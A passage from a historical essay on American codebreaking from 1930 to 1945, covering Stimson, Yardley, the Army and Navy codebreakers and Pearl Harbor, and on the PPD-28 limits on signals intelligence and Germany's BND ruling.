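The consequences depended on who was reading the cables. The American, British and Japanese civilian delegates had few secrets from one another, agreed on the basic issues and wanted a treaty. Ferris writes that a negotiator in Stimson's position might have suffered heavily against a hostile power with Britain's codebreakers. British officials, for example, learned from decrypts that Tokyo was extremely sensitive about its finances and was renegotiating large loans in London during the conference. They mentioned this weakness only politely and indirectly, partly because the British treasury wanted Japan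 to join the gold standard. A less friendly government might have threatened the loans.

The treaty turned out badly for Britain and the United States, though not because of anything GC&CS read. It left Japan the strongest power in the western Pacific. Japan's modern heavy cruisers were also about a third heavier than its navy admitted, a difference of about 35,000 tons in all, whether from cheating or from inexperience in design. Neither Japan's civilian leaders nor the British and Americans knew. GC&CS missed this large error in the figures under negotiation despite its unusually good access, although Coe and Vaynman may be right that governments could check limits on capital ships through espionage.

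### Who else read American codes

Probably in 1933, MacDonald himself warned the American diplomat William Bullitt that the British immediately decoded every message to or from the US embassy in London, and that the minister concerned had it on his desk the next morning. Webster places a similar warning, to a member of the American delegation, in 1930, but this may be the same episode. The remark became well known among American officials, who took British codebreaking far more seriously before the next London naval conference, in 1936.

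Ferris could not establish whether Japan's naval codebreakers were also solving American diplomatic messages in 1930. They would have had good reason to try, because London and Washington constantly consulted their ambassadors in Tokyo and revealed their bargaining positions in the process. In 1939 or 1940, Japanese agents entered the US consulate in Kobe and copied cipher material.

The evidence on Germany comes from captured documents and postwar interrogations. According to the Army Security Agency's *European Axis Signal Intelligence in World War II* (1946), the Germans read the State Department's Brown code, probably from 1938, and its Code A-1, probably from 1939. They may have started work much earlier. Zastrow, the German Foreign Office's expert on American systems, had been with its codebreaking section since December 1918 and led a group of nine by December 1939. But the Army Security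 Agency had little information about what the section achieved in between, so his long service does not prove that Germany was reading American telegrams when Stimson closed the bureau.

The Americans also did not find out how much Germany gained from the State Department messages, whose value the agency judged "not accurately known". It was more definite about the separate code used by American military attachés. In the summer of 1942 the Germans read the Cairo attaché's messages, which gave them unquestionably useful tactical intelligence during General Erwin Rommel's advance into Egypt. Stimson had faced no such hostile reader in London, but the damage again came from a compromised American code, not from the decision to stop breaking foreign ones.

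American suspicion of Britain outlasted the naval conferences. *The First Americans* (Sherman, 2016) recounts that in October 1940 the US Navy opposed exchanging codebreaking methods with the British because it feared they would use what they learned against American codes. In a letter of 25 February 1942 (copy in the Churchill Archives Centre), Winston Churchill told President Franklin Roosevelt that he had ordered work on American ciphers to stop once the two countries became allies. He asked Roosevelt to handle the matter personally and, ideally, to burn the letter.

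## The return of American codebreaking, 1930 to 1945

The Navy never stopped breaking codes after the Black Chamber closed, and the Army started again while Stimson was still Secretary of State, without telling the State Department. By the time Churchill wrote to Roosevelt in February 1942, Americans were reading Japan's most secret diplomatic messages, and Stimson, now Secretary of War, was receiving the translations.

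### The Navy's codebreakers

The Navy's section, OP-20-G, began in January 1924 as a research desk run by Lieutenant Laurance Safford with a civilian codebreaker, Agnes Meyer. According to Parker (2013), in *Pearl Harbor Revisited*, the Navy had apparently decided that Yardley's bureau was telling it too little about Japan's growing fleet. The desk started with a stolen copy of a Japanese naval codebook. Around 1922, FBI agents, naval intelligence officers and New York police had opened the safe of the Japanese consul general in New York and photographed the book page by page. Safford (1952), in *A Brief History of Communications Intelligence in the United States*, recalled that the Navy then had more readable messages than its one or two translators could handle.

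In May and June 1930, just after the London conference, the Japanese fleet held large manoeuvres in the Pacific, and the US Navy's station on Guam intercepted the radio traffic. As *The Origination and Evolution of Radio Traffic Analysis* recounts, the decrypts showed a full mobilisation and a mock capture of Guam and the Philippines. They also showed that Japan knew the American plan for a Pacific war.

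The Navy also worked on diplomatic messages. It had started in 1924, partly to train its staff, and had accumulated 10,000 Japanese messages by 1929. Safford wrote that between the closing of Yardley's bureau and the revival of Army codebreaking, the Navy was the only American source of Japanese diplomatic decrypts and tried to translate as many as it could. *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley* therefore overstates the loss, at least for Japan, when it claims that the closure left the country with no capability against foreign diplomatic messages.

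It is less clear who benefited from the Navy's codebreaking. In 1931 the acting director of naval intelligence returned $65,000 to the Treasury from a secret fund that had paid for interception equipment. Parker writes that the chief of naval operations, Admiral William Pratt, retaliated by barring naval intelligence from seeing any of the thousands of foreign messages the Navy deciphered each year. The ban lasted two years, until 1933.

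### The Signal Intelligence Service

On paper, the April 1929 order that moved codebreaking to the Signal Corps covered only enemy messages in wartime. Quinn (2013), in *Army Signal Corps Takes Control of Cryptography and Cryptanalysis*, points out that a 1927 law had made it illegal to intercept radio communications in the United States, and that the Signal Corps kept its work as secret as it could.

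In July 1929 the Signal Corps decided that its new Signal Intelligence Service would organise all work "on the basis of training for war rather than of active operations", as quoted in NSA's *Signal Intelligence Service* (2021). The Signal Corps would still accept any information about foreign countries that the training happened to produce. This exception was broad, because codebreakers learn by breaking real codes.

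Friedman, the service's chief civilian, hired his first three trainees in April 1930 at $2,000 a year. One was Frank Rowlett, a 21-year-old teacher from Virginia who had looked up "cryptanalyst" in the dictionary and not found it. The others, Abraham Sinkov and Solomon Kullback, had also studied mathematics. John Hurt, a congressman's nephew who spoke unusually good Japanese, joined soon after.

Hannah's *Frank B. Rowlett* gives Rowlett's account of a morning that June when Friedman took the three mathematicians to a locked, dusty room in the Munitions Building in Washington. It held Yardley's files, including foreign codes, the worksheets used to break them and hundreds of unsolved messages. That afternoon Friedman told them they had two missions, to give the Army secure codes and to intercept and solve foreign messages in peacetime and supply intelligence to the country's leaders. The second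 mission went well beyond what the Signal Corps had decided the year before.

Friedman also told them to keep quiet. The heads of Military Intelligence and the Signal Corps feared that the State Department would try to have the new service abolished if it found out. They had placed the service in the Signal Corps partly so that they could defend it as part of the Army's work on its own codes. Rowlett was recalling this about half a century later, but Safford also described intense secrecy after Stimson's ultimatum. He wrote that for a time the codebreakers could show their results only to the Chief Signal Officer, not even to Military Intelligence.

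Within eight months of the bureau's official closure, Army officers were hiding a new codebreaking office from the department that had closed the old one. The new office was very small, and its staff sometimes brought pencils and paper from home. Once, when funds ran out, they all took a month's unpaid leave.

### When the Army resumed

Accounts differ by several years on when the Army resumed work on foreign messages. The earliest date comes from Friedman's 1942 history, which NSA has released.

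| Account | Date | What the Army was doing |
|---|---|---|
| Friedman's history, released by NSA | Late 1929 | Reorganising, then training and research, with no supply of foreign messages |
| Safford | 1931 | Taking over Japanese diplomatic systems, using keys supplied by the Navy |
| Hannah | 1932 | Solving and translating current Japanese messages, part-time |
| Parker | About 1935 | Intercepting diplomatic messages at its own stations |

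Most of these dates mark different stages of the same revival. The accounts conflict mainly over interception. Rowlett remembered receiving considerable current traffic in 1932 from the Army's new intercept service. More came from Colonel Joseph Mauborgne, who recorded Japanese messages in the basement of his quarters in San Francisco. Parker, however, describes the Navy as the only source of intercepted Japanese traffic for several years in the early 1930s. Perhaps the Army's early supply was too small or too unofficial for Parker to count.

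The best date for the end of the Army's restraint is 1932, when the trainees first translated a current Japanese diplomatic message. Stimson was still Secretary of State and had not changed his mind, but the Army stopped observing a limit that he had never had the authority to impose on it.

The State Department had not changed its position. In 1933 the Army and Navy tried to divide the interception work, but the department rejected the part of the plan that had the Army collecting diplomatic messages. The Navy recorded the refusal on 10 April, about five weeks after Stimson left office. The services continued to cooperate to some extent despite the refusal.

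### Yardley publishes

Yardley had lost his job, with no pension, just as the Depression was beginning. Friedman noted in his 1942 history that people dismissed so abruptly might be tempted into indiscretions, but he wrote that all the dismissed staff stayed loyal except Yardley, who went home to Indiana and wrote *The American Black Chamber*. The 375-page book, published on 1 June 1931, described the bureau's methods and successes and printed some of its decrypts.

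In 1920 Yardley wrote that if the Japanese learned that Americans were reading their messages, they might change their codes so drastically that his bureau could never read them again. He later gave several reasons for publishing. He needed money, he thought the government had treated him badly, and he wanted Americans to know that other countries were still breaking codes. He also apparently thought the secrets no longer mattered, since the government had given up codebreaking. This is hard to believe, because in 1930 the Signal Corps had offered him work as a codebreaker and he had applied for a job with the Navy's codebreakers.

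Yardley resigned his Army Reserve commission with effect from 1 April 1931, a day before the first magazine extract from his book appeared, and later said he had done so to avoid a court martial. The Army's lawyers advised that the government could do little to stop publication.

The book caused its greatest uproar in Japan. Friedman put Tokyo sales of the translation at about 30,000 copies in less than a month, and two large newspapers serialised it. One headline read "Treachery at the Washington Conference". Critics blamed Shidehara, the foreign minister, for failing to change the diplomatic code when he was ambassador in Washington in 1921, and used the charge to attack the whole cabinet. Stimson had meant the closure as an act of trust, but it indirectly embarrassed one of the Japanese politicians most friendly to the United States.

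In August 1931 the Japanese Foreign Ministry's communications department asked to buy 138 copies of Yardley's book for its embassies and legations, as a warning about their codes. The ministry soon began replacing its hand-operated systems with a cipher machine. Friedman wrote that the British resented Yardley for publishing information they had given him as an officer, and that the book had probably led the Germans and Italians to improve their ciphers as well. In the United States, the bad publicity made it harder to fund the new service.

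Yardley then had a young journalist, Marie Stuart Klooz, write a second book for him, *Japanese Diplomatic Secrets*, based on copies of the messages his bureau had translated during the Washington conference. On 20 February 1933 a US marshal seized the manuscript at the Macmillan publishing company in New York.

At the State Department's request, Congress then passed a bill against such disclosures, which became law on 10 June 1933. Anyone who had seen a foreign diplomatic code through government employment and published it without permission faced up to ten years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The law also covered messages obtained in transit between a foreign government and its mission in the United States, but it did not forbid officials to read them. The State Department had thus obtained a law to keep the practice secret less than four years after Stimson, then its head, had ended it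 as a breach of good faith.

### The Navy's two lost years

In October 1931 the US Navy reported that it could no longer easily obtain information about a foreign navy's activities, because the systems for sending it had "undergone a complete change". Reconstructing them would take all its codebreakers at least two years. *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley* attributes the change to Japanese naval cipher machines and ultimately to Yardley's book.

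The dates make this doubtful. Safford wrote that the Japanese navy replaced its main code on 1 December 1930, six months before the book came out. Parker puts the change in February 1931, also before publication. Navy codebreakers did not recognise the new code until the autumn of 1931, about when the Navy made its estimate. They solved it in 1933, so the two-year forecast was roughly right, but a change Japan made before the book came out probably caused most of the delay.

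Yardley might still have contributed to the Japanese navy's change of code, if he did sell decrypts to the Japanese embassy in 1930. But the old code dated from 1918, so the navy hardly needed his warning to replace it. The case for blaming him is stronger for diplomatic messages, since the Foreign Ministry bought his book and changed its systems soon afterwards.

### Red and Purple

The Army began working on the first Japanese diplomatic cipher machine, which the Americans called Red, around 1936. Rowlett and Kullback saw that in any ten-day period, six letters appeared noticeably more or less often than the other twenty. They reconstructed the machine without having seen it, working out that it replaced vowels only with vowels and consonants only with consonants, and that it moved to a new setting after each letter, sometimes skipping extra steps. They confirmed this when they found the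 Japanese word *oyobi*, meaning "and", in two places in a very long message.

The Army and Navy disagree about who deserves the credit. According to Rowlett, the Navy had solved a similar machine but would offer only a hint, which did not help. Safford wrote that the Navy gave the Army full technical details, rebuilt equipment and its method of solution. Each man was defending his own service, and neither account is conclusive.

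It is also unclear how long Red went unread. Rowlett believed Japan had been using it since at least 1932, which would mean the Army missed several years of important messages. Safford dated its introduction to the winter of 1935–36, in which case the Army caught up quickly. By the end of 1938, according to Rowlett, his group could read every Japanese diplomatic system then in use.

On 20 March 1939 Japan's embassy in Warsaw sent three messages that the Americans could not read, encrypted on a new machine they named Purple. The machine encrypted six letters of the alphabet separately from the other twenty. The Army solved the six within weeks but did not solve the twenty until September 1940, when Genevieve Grotjan, an Army codebreaker, found the pattern that led to the solution. Engineers then built copies of the machine. According to the Department of Defense's *The "Magic" Background of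 Pearl Harbor* (1977), American codebreakers had solved some of Japan's highest-grade diplomatic systems by the autumn of 1940, and the government began reading Japanese diplomatic messages from around the world as they were sent.

Friedman and Rowlett disagreed about the effect of Yardley's book. Friedman thought it had jolted Japan out of its "blissful ignorance" and caused difficulties that were still growing in 1942. Rowlett thought it had done some good, because better Japanese ciphers forced the Americans to improve while they still had time to master the new systems before the war. But Rowlett had the benefit of hindsight, since nobody could have known in 1931 that the Army would solve Purple in time. Friedman thought the margin was narrow. He wrote that if the work had begun only in December 1941, it would have taken at least another two years and might not have succeeded at all.

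### Stimson as Secretary of War

Stimson returned to government in 1940, and the Army's decrypts reached him daily. *Diplomatic Messages* lists him and Secretary of State Cordell Hull among those who received the Japanese translations in 1941. His memoir, in the extracts Friedman filed with the Armed Forces Security Agency, calls it a "curious irony" that one of his main concerns in military intelligence was the work he had banished from the State Department.

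Stimson had told Bundy that war and peace called for different conduct, but the memoir gives the broader reason that by 1940 world conditions no longer allowed governments to act on mutual trust. It dates the change to 1931, when lawlessness among nations began to rise. On this view, the 1929 policy had been right for its time and lapsed when the conditions for it disappeared.

This is more persuasive, but Stimson had set no test in advance for when trust had failed, and he did not reopen codebreaking at the State Department after Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931. He also did not argue that any country had taken advantage of the closure. He changed his practice because of Japan's and Germany's broader conduct, and by then other officials had already rebuilt the capability.

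Stimson went on to expand American codebreaking. In early 1942, with his assistant John McCloy, he set up a special unit under Alfred McCormack, a New York lawyer, to analyse the decrypts. He also supported General George Marshall, the Army chief of staff, in overcoming American resistance to working with British intelligence.

### Did the closure contribute to Pearl Harbor?

When Japan surprised the US Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, American codebreaking was strongest against diplomatic messages, the work Stimson had shut down. Safford wrote that all important messages from Tokyo to Washington on 6 and 7 December used keys the Americans had already predicted, so the only delay was in decoding and translating them. Stimson's critics could point to the attack, but if the closure had left the country unprepared, the weakness should have been in diplomatic codebreaking.

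The main gap was in Japanese naval messages. In June 1939 Japan introduced the fleet code that Americans called JN-25. It turned words into five-digit numbers, which clerks disguised by adding other numbers from a book. In December 1940 the U.S. Navy had 36 codebreakers in Washington and could spare only two to five of them for this code. Japan replaced the codebook that month, and by the time of the attack on Pearl Harbor the Navy had not recovered enough of the new one to read current messages.

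Parker reports that the unread messages held important details of the force that attacked Pearl Harbor, including its organisation, objective and whereabouts. He thinks reading them in time would probably have changed the early course of the war. He blames the failure to read them on shortages of money and staff, a reluctance to train civilians, and orders that put diplomatic messages first. None of these can be traced directly to Stimson, whose decision had not applied to the Navy.

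The Black Chamber's closure may have indirectly affected the Navy's work on JN-25. When Purple became readable, the Army had too few Japanese translators and asked the Navy for help. The two services agreed to process the diplomatic messages on alternate days. By early December 1941, according to Safford, this was taking half of the Navy's Japanese translation effort and 12 per cent of its decryption effort. If the Army had not had to start again with four trainees in 1930, it might have managed alone and left the Navy free to work on JN-25.

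But keeping Yardley's bureau open would probably not have provided those people. It had only one Japanese translator, and its budget had fallen to $25,000. Friedman and Safford both wrote that it did no training or research. Friedman had reason to disparage the office he replaced, but Safford, a Navy officer, had less. The new service trained its recruits from the start and taught them to attack cipher machines, which proved to be the skill they needed most.

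The Army also failed to read Japanese military codes. According to Benson's *A History of U.S. Communications Intelligence during World War II* (1997), it had 106,000 Japanese army messages available in 1940 and solved none of them. Friedman explained that from 1930 to 1940 his small staff could do little more than keep up with the diplomatic systems, which Military Intelligence was demanding. Years of low funding contributed to this failure, but Yardley's bureau had also concentrated on diplomatic messages.

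The government also made poor use of what it could read. Stimson concedes in his memoir that a unit like McCormack's might have warned of Japan's interest in the fleet at Hawaii, had it existed in 1941. Neither the Army nor the Navy commander there had the facilities to decode Japanese diplomatic messages. Safford, who had spent years building the Navy's codebreaking, blamed the Army's General Staff and the Navy's operations office for failing to use good intelligence. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but congressional investigators also asked how the attack could have succeeded when the government had "some of the finest intelligence available in our history".

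The closure therefore explains little about Pearl Harbor. It interrupted the Army's work for about three years, and it gave Yardley a grievance and a reason to sell his story. But the Army had recovered by 1940, and the most damaging failures were in naval codebreaking and in analysis.

Friedman nevertheless took the interruption as a warning, and in 1942 he argued that the Army should never again let codebreaking lapse in peacetime, because ciphers improve in small steps and codebreakers who fall behind may not catch up. On 15 September 1945, during Stimson's last week as Secretary of War, the Army brought its codebreaking together in a new Army Security Agency under the director of military intelligence.

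## What Presidential Policy Directive 28 limited

American governments followed Friedman's advice for the next seven decades. President Harry Truman created the National Security Agency (NSA) early in the cold war, and by 2013 it could intercept much of the world's private communication. Unlike Stimson, who had limited codebreaking in secret and on his own initiative, Obama limited signals intelligence publicly, seven months after newspapers began publishing NSA documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor.

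### The pressures of 2013

Snowden's documents showed that the NSA kept records of Americans' telephone calls, gathered foreigners' messages with the help of technology companies and monitored the leaders of friendly countries. The agency had monitored the mobile phone of the German chancellor, Angela Merkel. According to Machtiger's *Fixing PPD-28*, a law journal study of the directive, Obama's approval rating in Germany fell from 75 to 43 per cent. President Dilma Rousseff of Brazil, another target, cancelled a state visit to Washington.

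American technology firms feared losing foreign customers, and leaders of companies including Apple and Google went to the White House to ask for reform. In July 2013 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, surveyed its members outside the United States and found that 66 per cent had either cancelled a project with an American cloud provider or become less likely to use one. Analysts estimated that the industry could lose between $35 billion and $180 billion. Severson (2015), in *American Surveillance of Non-U.S. Persons*, suspects that these estimates were too high, since the people producing them had reasons to exaggerate. Facebook's share price more than tripled between June 2013 and March 2015, but Obama had to decide on reform before anyone could know that.

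Obama had also asked an outside panel for advice, and the President's Review Group on Intelligence and Communications Technologies delivered its report, *Liberty and Security in a Changing World*, in December 2013. SecurityWeek reported that the panel did not propose a ban on monitoring foreign leaders, but wanted any monitoring to be based on a real security threat and approved at the highest level. The panel went further on bulk collection. According to *White House Publishes Report on Government Surveillance Programs*, a summary by the law firm Hunton, it proposed a general rule against collecting and storing masses of unexamined personal information to search later. Obama did not adopt that rule for foreigners' messages.

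Announcing the directive in *Remarks on United States Signals Intelligence and Electronic Surveillance Programs*, Obama (2014) said that "we cannot unilaterally disarm our intelligence agencies". He said other countries, including some that had feigned surprise at Snowden's disclosures, were constantly probing American networks. He acknowledged that few spy agencies, if any, limit what they do abroad, and said nobody expected Russia to consider the privacy of people in other countries.

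Obama did not ask any other government to adopt similar limits, either in the speech or in the directive. He hoped to regain the trust of allies, foreign citizens and the customers of American firms, which did not depend on China or Russia limiting their own surveillance. He therefore relied less on reciprocity than Osgood's method requires.

### Limits on collection and on bulk data

The first four of the directive's six sections contain its limits. Section 1 covers all signals intelligence. Collection must serve a foreign intelligence or counterintelligence purpose, and a law or presidential order must authorise it. Agencies may not collect intelligence to suppress dissent, or to disadvantage people because of their ethnicity, race, gender, sexual orientation or religion. They also may not take trade secrets to give American companies a competitive advantage. They must make their collection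 "as tailored as feasible" and give priority to suitable alternatives, such as diplomatic or public sources.

These principles ruled out little that the agencies wanted to do. The directive uses the definition of foreign intelligence in Executive Order 12333, the 1981 order that governs most American spying abroad, and that definition includes information about the activities of any foreign person. Severson notes that the agencies already worked to priorities approved by the president and that untargeted collection wastes their resources. He also considers "as tailored as feasible" weaker than the rule for collection on Americans, which requires the least intrusive method. Reading everything in one person's email account, for example, is narrowly tailored but very intrusive.

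Section 2 deals with data collected in bulk, which agencies may use only to detect and counter:

- espionage and other threats or activities by foreign powers against the United States and its interests
- terrorism
- weapons of mass destruction
- cybersecurity threats
- threats to American or allied forces and other personnel
- international crime, including illicit finance and sanctions evasion connected with the other five

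Read strictly, this list of six purposes would stop an analyst from searching bulk data just to learn an ally's position in trade talks, the kind of information British negotiators had about other delegations in 1930. But the analyst could get the same information by targeting the ally's officials, because section 2 does not apply to targeted collection. Machtiger thinks the six purposes include almost every reason an intelligence agency would have for collecting in bulk.

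The directive let bulk collection continue, reasoning that new threats are hard to find among ordinary communications. It also called for a study of whether software could make targeted collection a practical substitute. In 2015 a National Research Council committee concluded that no software could fully replace bulk collection. An agency that discovers a new suspect can look up that person's earlier communications only if it has already stored them.

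### Sensitive targets and foreigners' privacy

Section 3 addresses embarrassments like the one the Merkel disclosure caused. Each department that helps set signals intelligence priorities must review them every year and advise the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies, whether to keep each one. Officials must weigh an activity's value against the damage its disclosure would cause. A classified annex adds to the process for reviewing sensitive targets. These requirements do not apply to covert action, human intelligence operations, or signals intelligence that supports combat. Severson calls the change modest because officials can acknowledge a risk and proceed anyway.

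Section 4 departed further from earlier practice. Until 2014, American rules on keeping and sharing intercepted messages protected "US persons", mainly citizens and permanent residents. As a matter of policy, the government treated people from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, its closest intelligence partners, the same way. It had made no public commitment to protect anyone else's privacy.

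Under section 4, an agency may keep or share a foreigner's personal information only if Executive Order 12333 would let it keep or share comparable information about an American. If no one has determined that the information meets that test, the agency must delete it after five years, unless the Director of National Intelligence expressly decides that keeping it serves national security. Agencies must apply their rules equally to all nationalities, but only "to the maximum extent feasible consistent with the national security".

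The section also required agencies to audit their compliance and to publish their procedures within a year, as far as secrecy allowed. If an agency seriously mishandled a foreigner's information, the director would consider whether to tell that person's government. The State Department had to name an official to hear foreign governments' complaints about American signals intelligence, and in March 2014 it gave the job to an under secretary.

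### What the directive left alone

A footnote exempts data "temporarily acquired to facilitate targeted collection" from the limits on bulk data. An agency might, for example, take in all the traffic on a cable, scan it for a suspect's address and keep only the matches. The directive does not define "temporarily", and Machtiger notes that the word could mean fractions of a second or years. Another footnote exempts work to test or develop signals intelligence capabilities from most of the directive.

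The six permitted purposes can also change. The directive calls for an annual review that can recommend additions, and it requires publication of the current list only as far as national security permits. A government could therefore add a seventh purpose without announcing it.

PPD-28 has the same legal force as an executive order, so it did not lapse when Obama left office. But any president may amend or revoke it, and Congress did not turn it into law. Under its last section, the directive creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the United States in court.

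### The promise about allied leaders

In the speech accompanying the directive, Obama said the United States would not monitor the communications of heads of state and government of its "close friends and allies" unless there was a compelling national security purpose. This commitment probably mattered most to Merkel, but it does not appear in the directive's published text. Obama also said that if he wanted to know what such leaders thought, he would phone them.

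Obama's promise resembled Stimson's belief that governments should deal with friendly ambassadors as gentlemen, but it covered far fewer people. Taken literally, it protected a chancellor but not her ministers, advisers or ambassadors. Obama said in the same speech that American agencies would keep gathering information about governments' intentions. He did not name the leaders it covered, but according to Machtiger, later reporting put the number at 25 or more.

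Foreign leaders could not confirm that the monitoring had stopped, or learn whether American officials had found a compelling reason to continue it. Still, ending the surveillance of a leader such as Merkel meant giving up something the NSA had been doing. It is harder to show that most of the directive's other provisions ended existing practices.

### One message before and after 2014

Suppose a teacher in Lisbon emails her brother in Brazil, and the NSA collects the message in bulk from a cable outside the United States. Neither is a target. The table shows how the rules apply to the message at each stage. It draws on Severson and on the *Report to the President on the Implementation of Presidential Policy Directive 28* by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent government agency that examines counterterrorism programmes.

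| Stage | Before 2014 | Under PPD-28 |
|---|---|---|
| **Collecting** | No rule protects her from bulk collection | The NSA may still collect the message in bulk |
| **Searching** | Analysts search for the same six purposes, but no rule confines them to these | A written rule confines searches to the six purposes |
| **Keeping it unexamined** | The NSA normally deletes it within five years | The same, but only the Director of National Intelligence can extend the period |
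| **Reporting on it** | The NSA does so only if its intelligence mission requires it | The information must relate to an authorised intelligence requirement |
| **Complaining** | She has almost no means of redress | The directive gives her no right she can enforce |

Much of the middle column is based on what NSA staff told the board in December 2015, which outsiders cannot check. But the agency had a plausible reason for deleting foreigners' messages before any rule required it. Any unexamined message might contain information about an American, so the agency applied its five-year limit on keeping Americans' information to everyone.

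The NSA might still be able to keep the message for more than five years. If the teacher had encrypted it, the five years would begin only once the NSA could read it. According to Lawfare's *NSA, CIA, and FBI Implementation of PPD-28*, the NSA may keep a message indefinitely if it relates to an authorised intelligence requirement or a crime, or indicates a threat to someone's safety.

The teacher would also remain less protected than an American if the message proved useful. The NSA may include a foreigner's personal information in a report if it is "related to" an intelligence requirement. It may identify an American only if this is necessary to understand the intelligence or judge its importance. Otherwise, it replaces the name with a general label.

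### How the agencies carried it out

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued guidance in 2014 that softened the directive. Obama had written that agencies "shall" treat foreigners' information by the standards for Americans, but the office wrote that they "should consider" doing so. Severson thinks the change may reflect disagreement among the 17 intelligence agencies. The agencies published their own procedures in early 2015.

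The NSA changed little beyond its administrative procedures. It wrote the six purposes into its rules, revised its training and began asking the director for permission to keep unexamined data for more than five years.

The CIA changed more, adopting a new rule that confined its use of bulk data to the six purposes. It also sometimes applied the directive's protections to everything in databases that mixed intercepted messages with reports from human sources, although PPD-28 covers only signals intelligence. Journalist Charlie Savage had already concluded that the directive largely put existing agency practice in writing. In *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board releases PPD-28 surveillance report* (2018), he singles out the CIA's treatment of these databases as an exception.

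The FBI said it did not conduct signals intelligence. But because a footnote in PPD-28 mentions the bureau, the FBI applied the directive to messages collected under Section 702, a law that lets the government obtain targeted foreigners' communications from American companies. Machtiger found that the FBI's separate rules for Section 702 allowed a senior FBI official to extend the five-year limit, a decision the directive had reserved for the Director of National Intelligence. Neither the bureau's published PPD-28 procedures nor the oversight board mentioned this exception.

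### What the oversight board found

The board adopted its report unanimously on 14 December 2016. The report took no position on whether the policy was wise and relied mainly on agencies' briefings and written procedures. Its chief criticism was that PPD-28 never defines "signals intelligence", so each agency had to decide which of its activities the directive covered. The FBI, for instance, exempted surveillance of targets a court had individually approved, while the NSA did not.

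The board made four recommendations. It asked for common criteria for deciding what PPD-28 covered, and it asked agencies to consider the effects on both privacy and intelligence work before applying the directive to mixed databases. The government was planning to let more agencies see the NSA's unexamined intercepts, and the board recommended that those agencies update their rules and training first. It also recommended that all agencies keep their public procedures up to date.

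Four members added separate opinions. Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins, both Republicans, had "significant reservations" about protecting foreigners whose governments did not protect Americans in the same way. They thought confused agencies had felt obliged to find something to apply the directive to, and they urged the CIA to suspend the deletion rule where it would also destroy records that PPD-28 was never meant to cover.

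James Dempsey and Patricia Wald called the directive a milestone because it was the first formal rule to set significant limits on spying against foreigners abroad. They noted that nobody had given the board a measure of how useful the CIA's older records were. They also defended applying PPD-28 broadly, arguing that American credibility would suffer if the government publicly promised privacy but was found to have quietly exempted similar data.

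The Trump administration at first refused to publish the report, despite requests from Senator Ron Wyden and the European Union, according to Gorski's *Secret Government Report Shows Gaping Holes in Privacy Protections From U.S. Surveillance* (2018). The board released a redacted version on 16 October 2018, after Savage requested it under the Freedom of Information Act. This version omits most of the passage on the classified annex, so it reveals little about how officials reviewed sensitive targets.

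### The loopholes and the government's reply

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, called the protections "largely illusory". Its main example in *The Obama administration promised privacy protections for foreigners abroad* is Upstream, a Section 702 programme in which the government searches internet traffic for targets' communications. EFF argues that the exemption for temporary data seems to leave everything acquired this way outside PPD-28. It also objects that the directive explicitly permits bulk collection from foreigners and that the six purposes are very broad.

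The point about Upstream goes too far. The footnote suspends only the limits in section 2, so the rules in section 4 on keeping and sharing personal information still apply to the messages the government retains. All three agencies also said they applied the directive to communications collected under Section 702. But EFF is right that the footnote lets the government scan the traffic of vast numbers of people not suspected of anything. Severson also warns that an agency could hold bulk data "temporarily" and search it for purposes other than the six permitted. The NSA reads the exemption as covering only the processing needed to pick out particular communications for analysts, though another president could approve a broader reading.

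Targeted collection can also be very large. If the NSA targets the internet address of a foreign company's site, it may acquire all the traffic to and from that address. The National Research Council committee found no clear line between bulk and targeted collection, so an agency could sometimes avoid the section 2 limits by using a broad search term.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence replied on the day the board's report came out. Its *Status of Implementation of PPD-28* (2018) described the directive as reinforcing longstanding intelligence practices. It also confirmed that PPD-28 covered Section 702 collection, which addressed part of the board's complaint about definitions, but the government kept the full list of covered programmes secret.

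This reply largely concedes the critics' main factual claim, that PPD-28 changed little in practice. The government and its critics differ more over how well the old practices protected foreigners. If the agencies were already as careful as they told the board, they lost little intelligence under the directive, but practices they could have quietly dropped became written rules that only a president could withdraw. Goldsmith, whom Machtiger quotes, thought PPD-28 lacked "sharp teeth" and would probably not materially affect American collection. He also thought it entitled the United States to claim that its protections for foreigners were the strongest of any signals intelligence agency in the world.

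## How other governments responded to PPD-28, and what replaced it

Goldsmith thought American protections for foreigners were the strongest in the world, which would mean that no other government had matched them. Manpearl and Slick (2019) objected in *Revisiting Legacy Restrictions on the Intelligence Community’s Handling of SIGINT Data* that no European government had reciprocated with similar privacy protections for Americans, and that the governments that had protested in 2013 "went mute" once PPD-28 covered their citizens. Eric Manpearl is a lawyer, and Steve Slick served in the CIA's clandestine service and on President George W. Bush's National Security Council staff. They thought PPD-28 was an exaggerated response to a mostly cynical complaint, and they wanted the Trump administration to consider withdrawing the directive's limits on foreigners' data.

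A European law that protects Americans counts as reciprocation only if PPD-28 helped bring it about. Washington made some effort to spread its approach. Three months after the directive, according to Machtiger, Secretary of State John Kerry presented four principles for surveillance that he called universal: the rule of law, legitimate purpose, oversight and transparency. But PPD-28 protected foreigners whether or not their governments adopted these principles.

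### Germany before and after its court's ruling

Germany had protested loudly about Merkel's phone, but its foreign intelligence service, the BND, had taken part in the global surveillance that Snowden disclosed, as the digital-rights network EDRi points out. In 2016 the German parliament passed the first law authorizing the BND's surveillance of communications abroad. The law let the BND tap networks, collect any message between foreigners in other countries and search the results for phone numbers, email addresses or topics. The BND could also keep, for six months, unfiltered records of who had contacted whom.

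The law required the BND to filter out and delete messages involving Germans or anyone in Germany. Machtiger notes that it also gave special protection to European Union institutions, member states and citizens, but none to Americans. Obama had extended privacy safeguards to Germans two years earlier.

The Federal Constitutional Court ruled on 19 May 2020 that the law was unconstitutional in that form. GFF, a German civil-rights organisation, had brought the case with an alliance of media organisations (*BND Act on worldwide mass surveillance*). Most of the complainants were journalists who reported on human rights violations in conflict zones and authoritarian states. The court held that fundamental rights bind the German state wherever it acts, and that the rights to private telecommunications and a free press protect foreigners in other countries (*In their current form, the Federal Intelligence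 Service's powers to conduct surveillance*, 2020). Parliament had assumed that these rights did not apply, so it had not written the safeguards they require.

The court accepted that Germany needs foreign intelligence and may collect messages without suspecting anyone in particular. But it told parliament to limit the volume of data and the geographical area covered, define the purposes precisely, and give lawyers and journalists extra protection. It also required that an independent body be able to examine the whole process continuously. The old rules could stay in force until the end of 2021. Parliament rewrote them that year and set up an Independent Control Council, with senior federal judges among its members.

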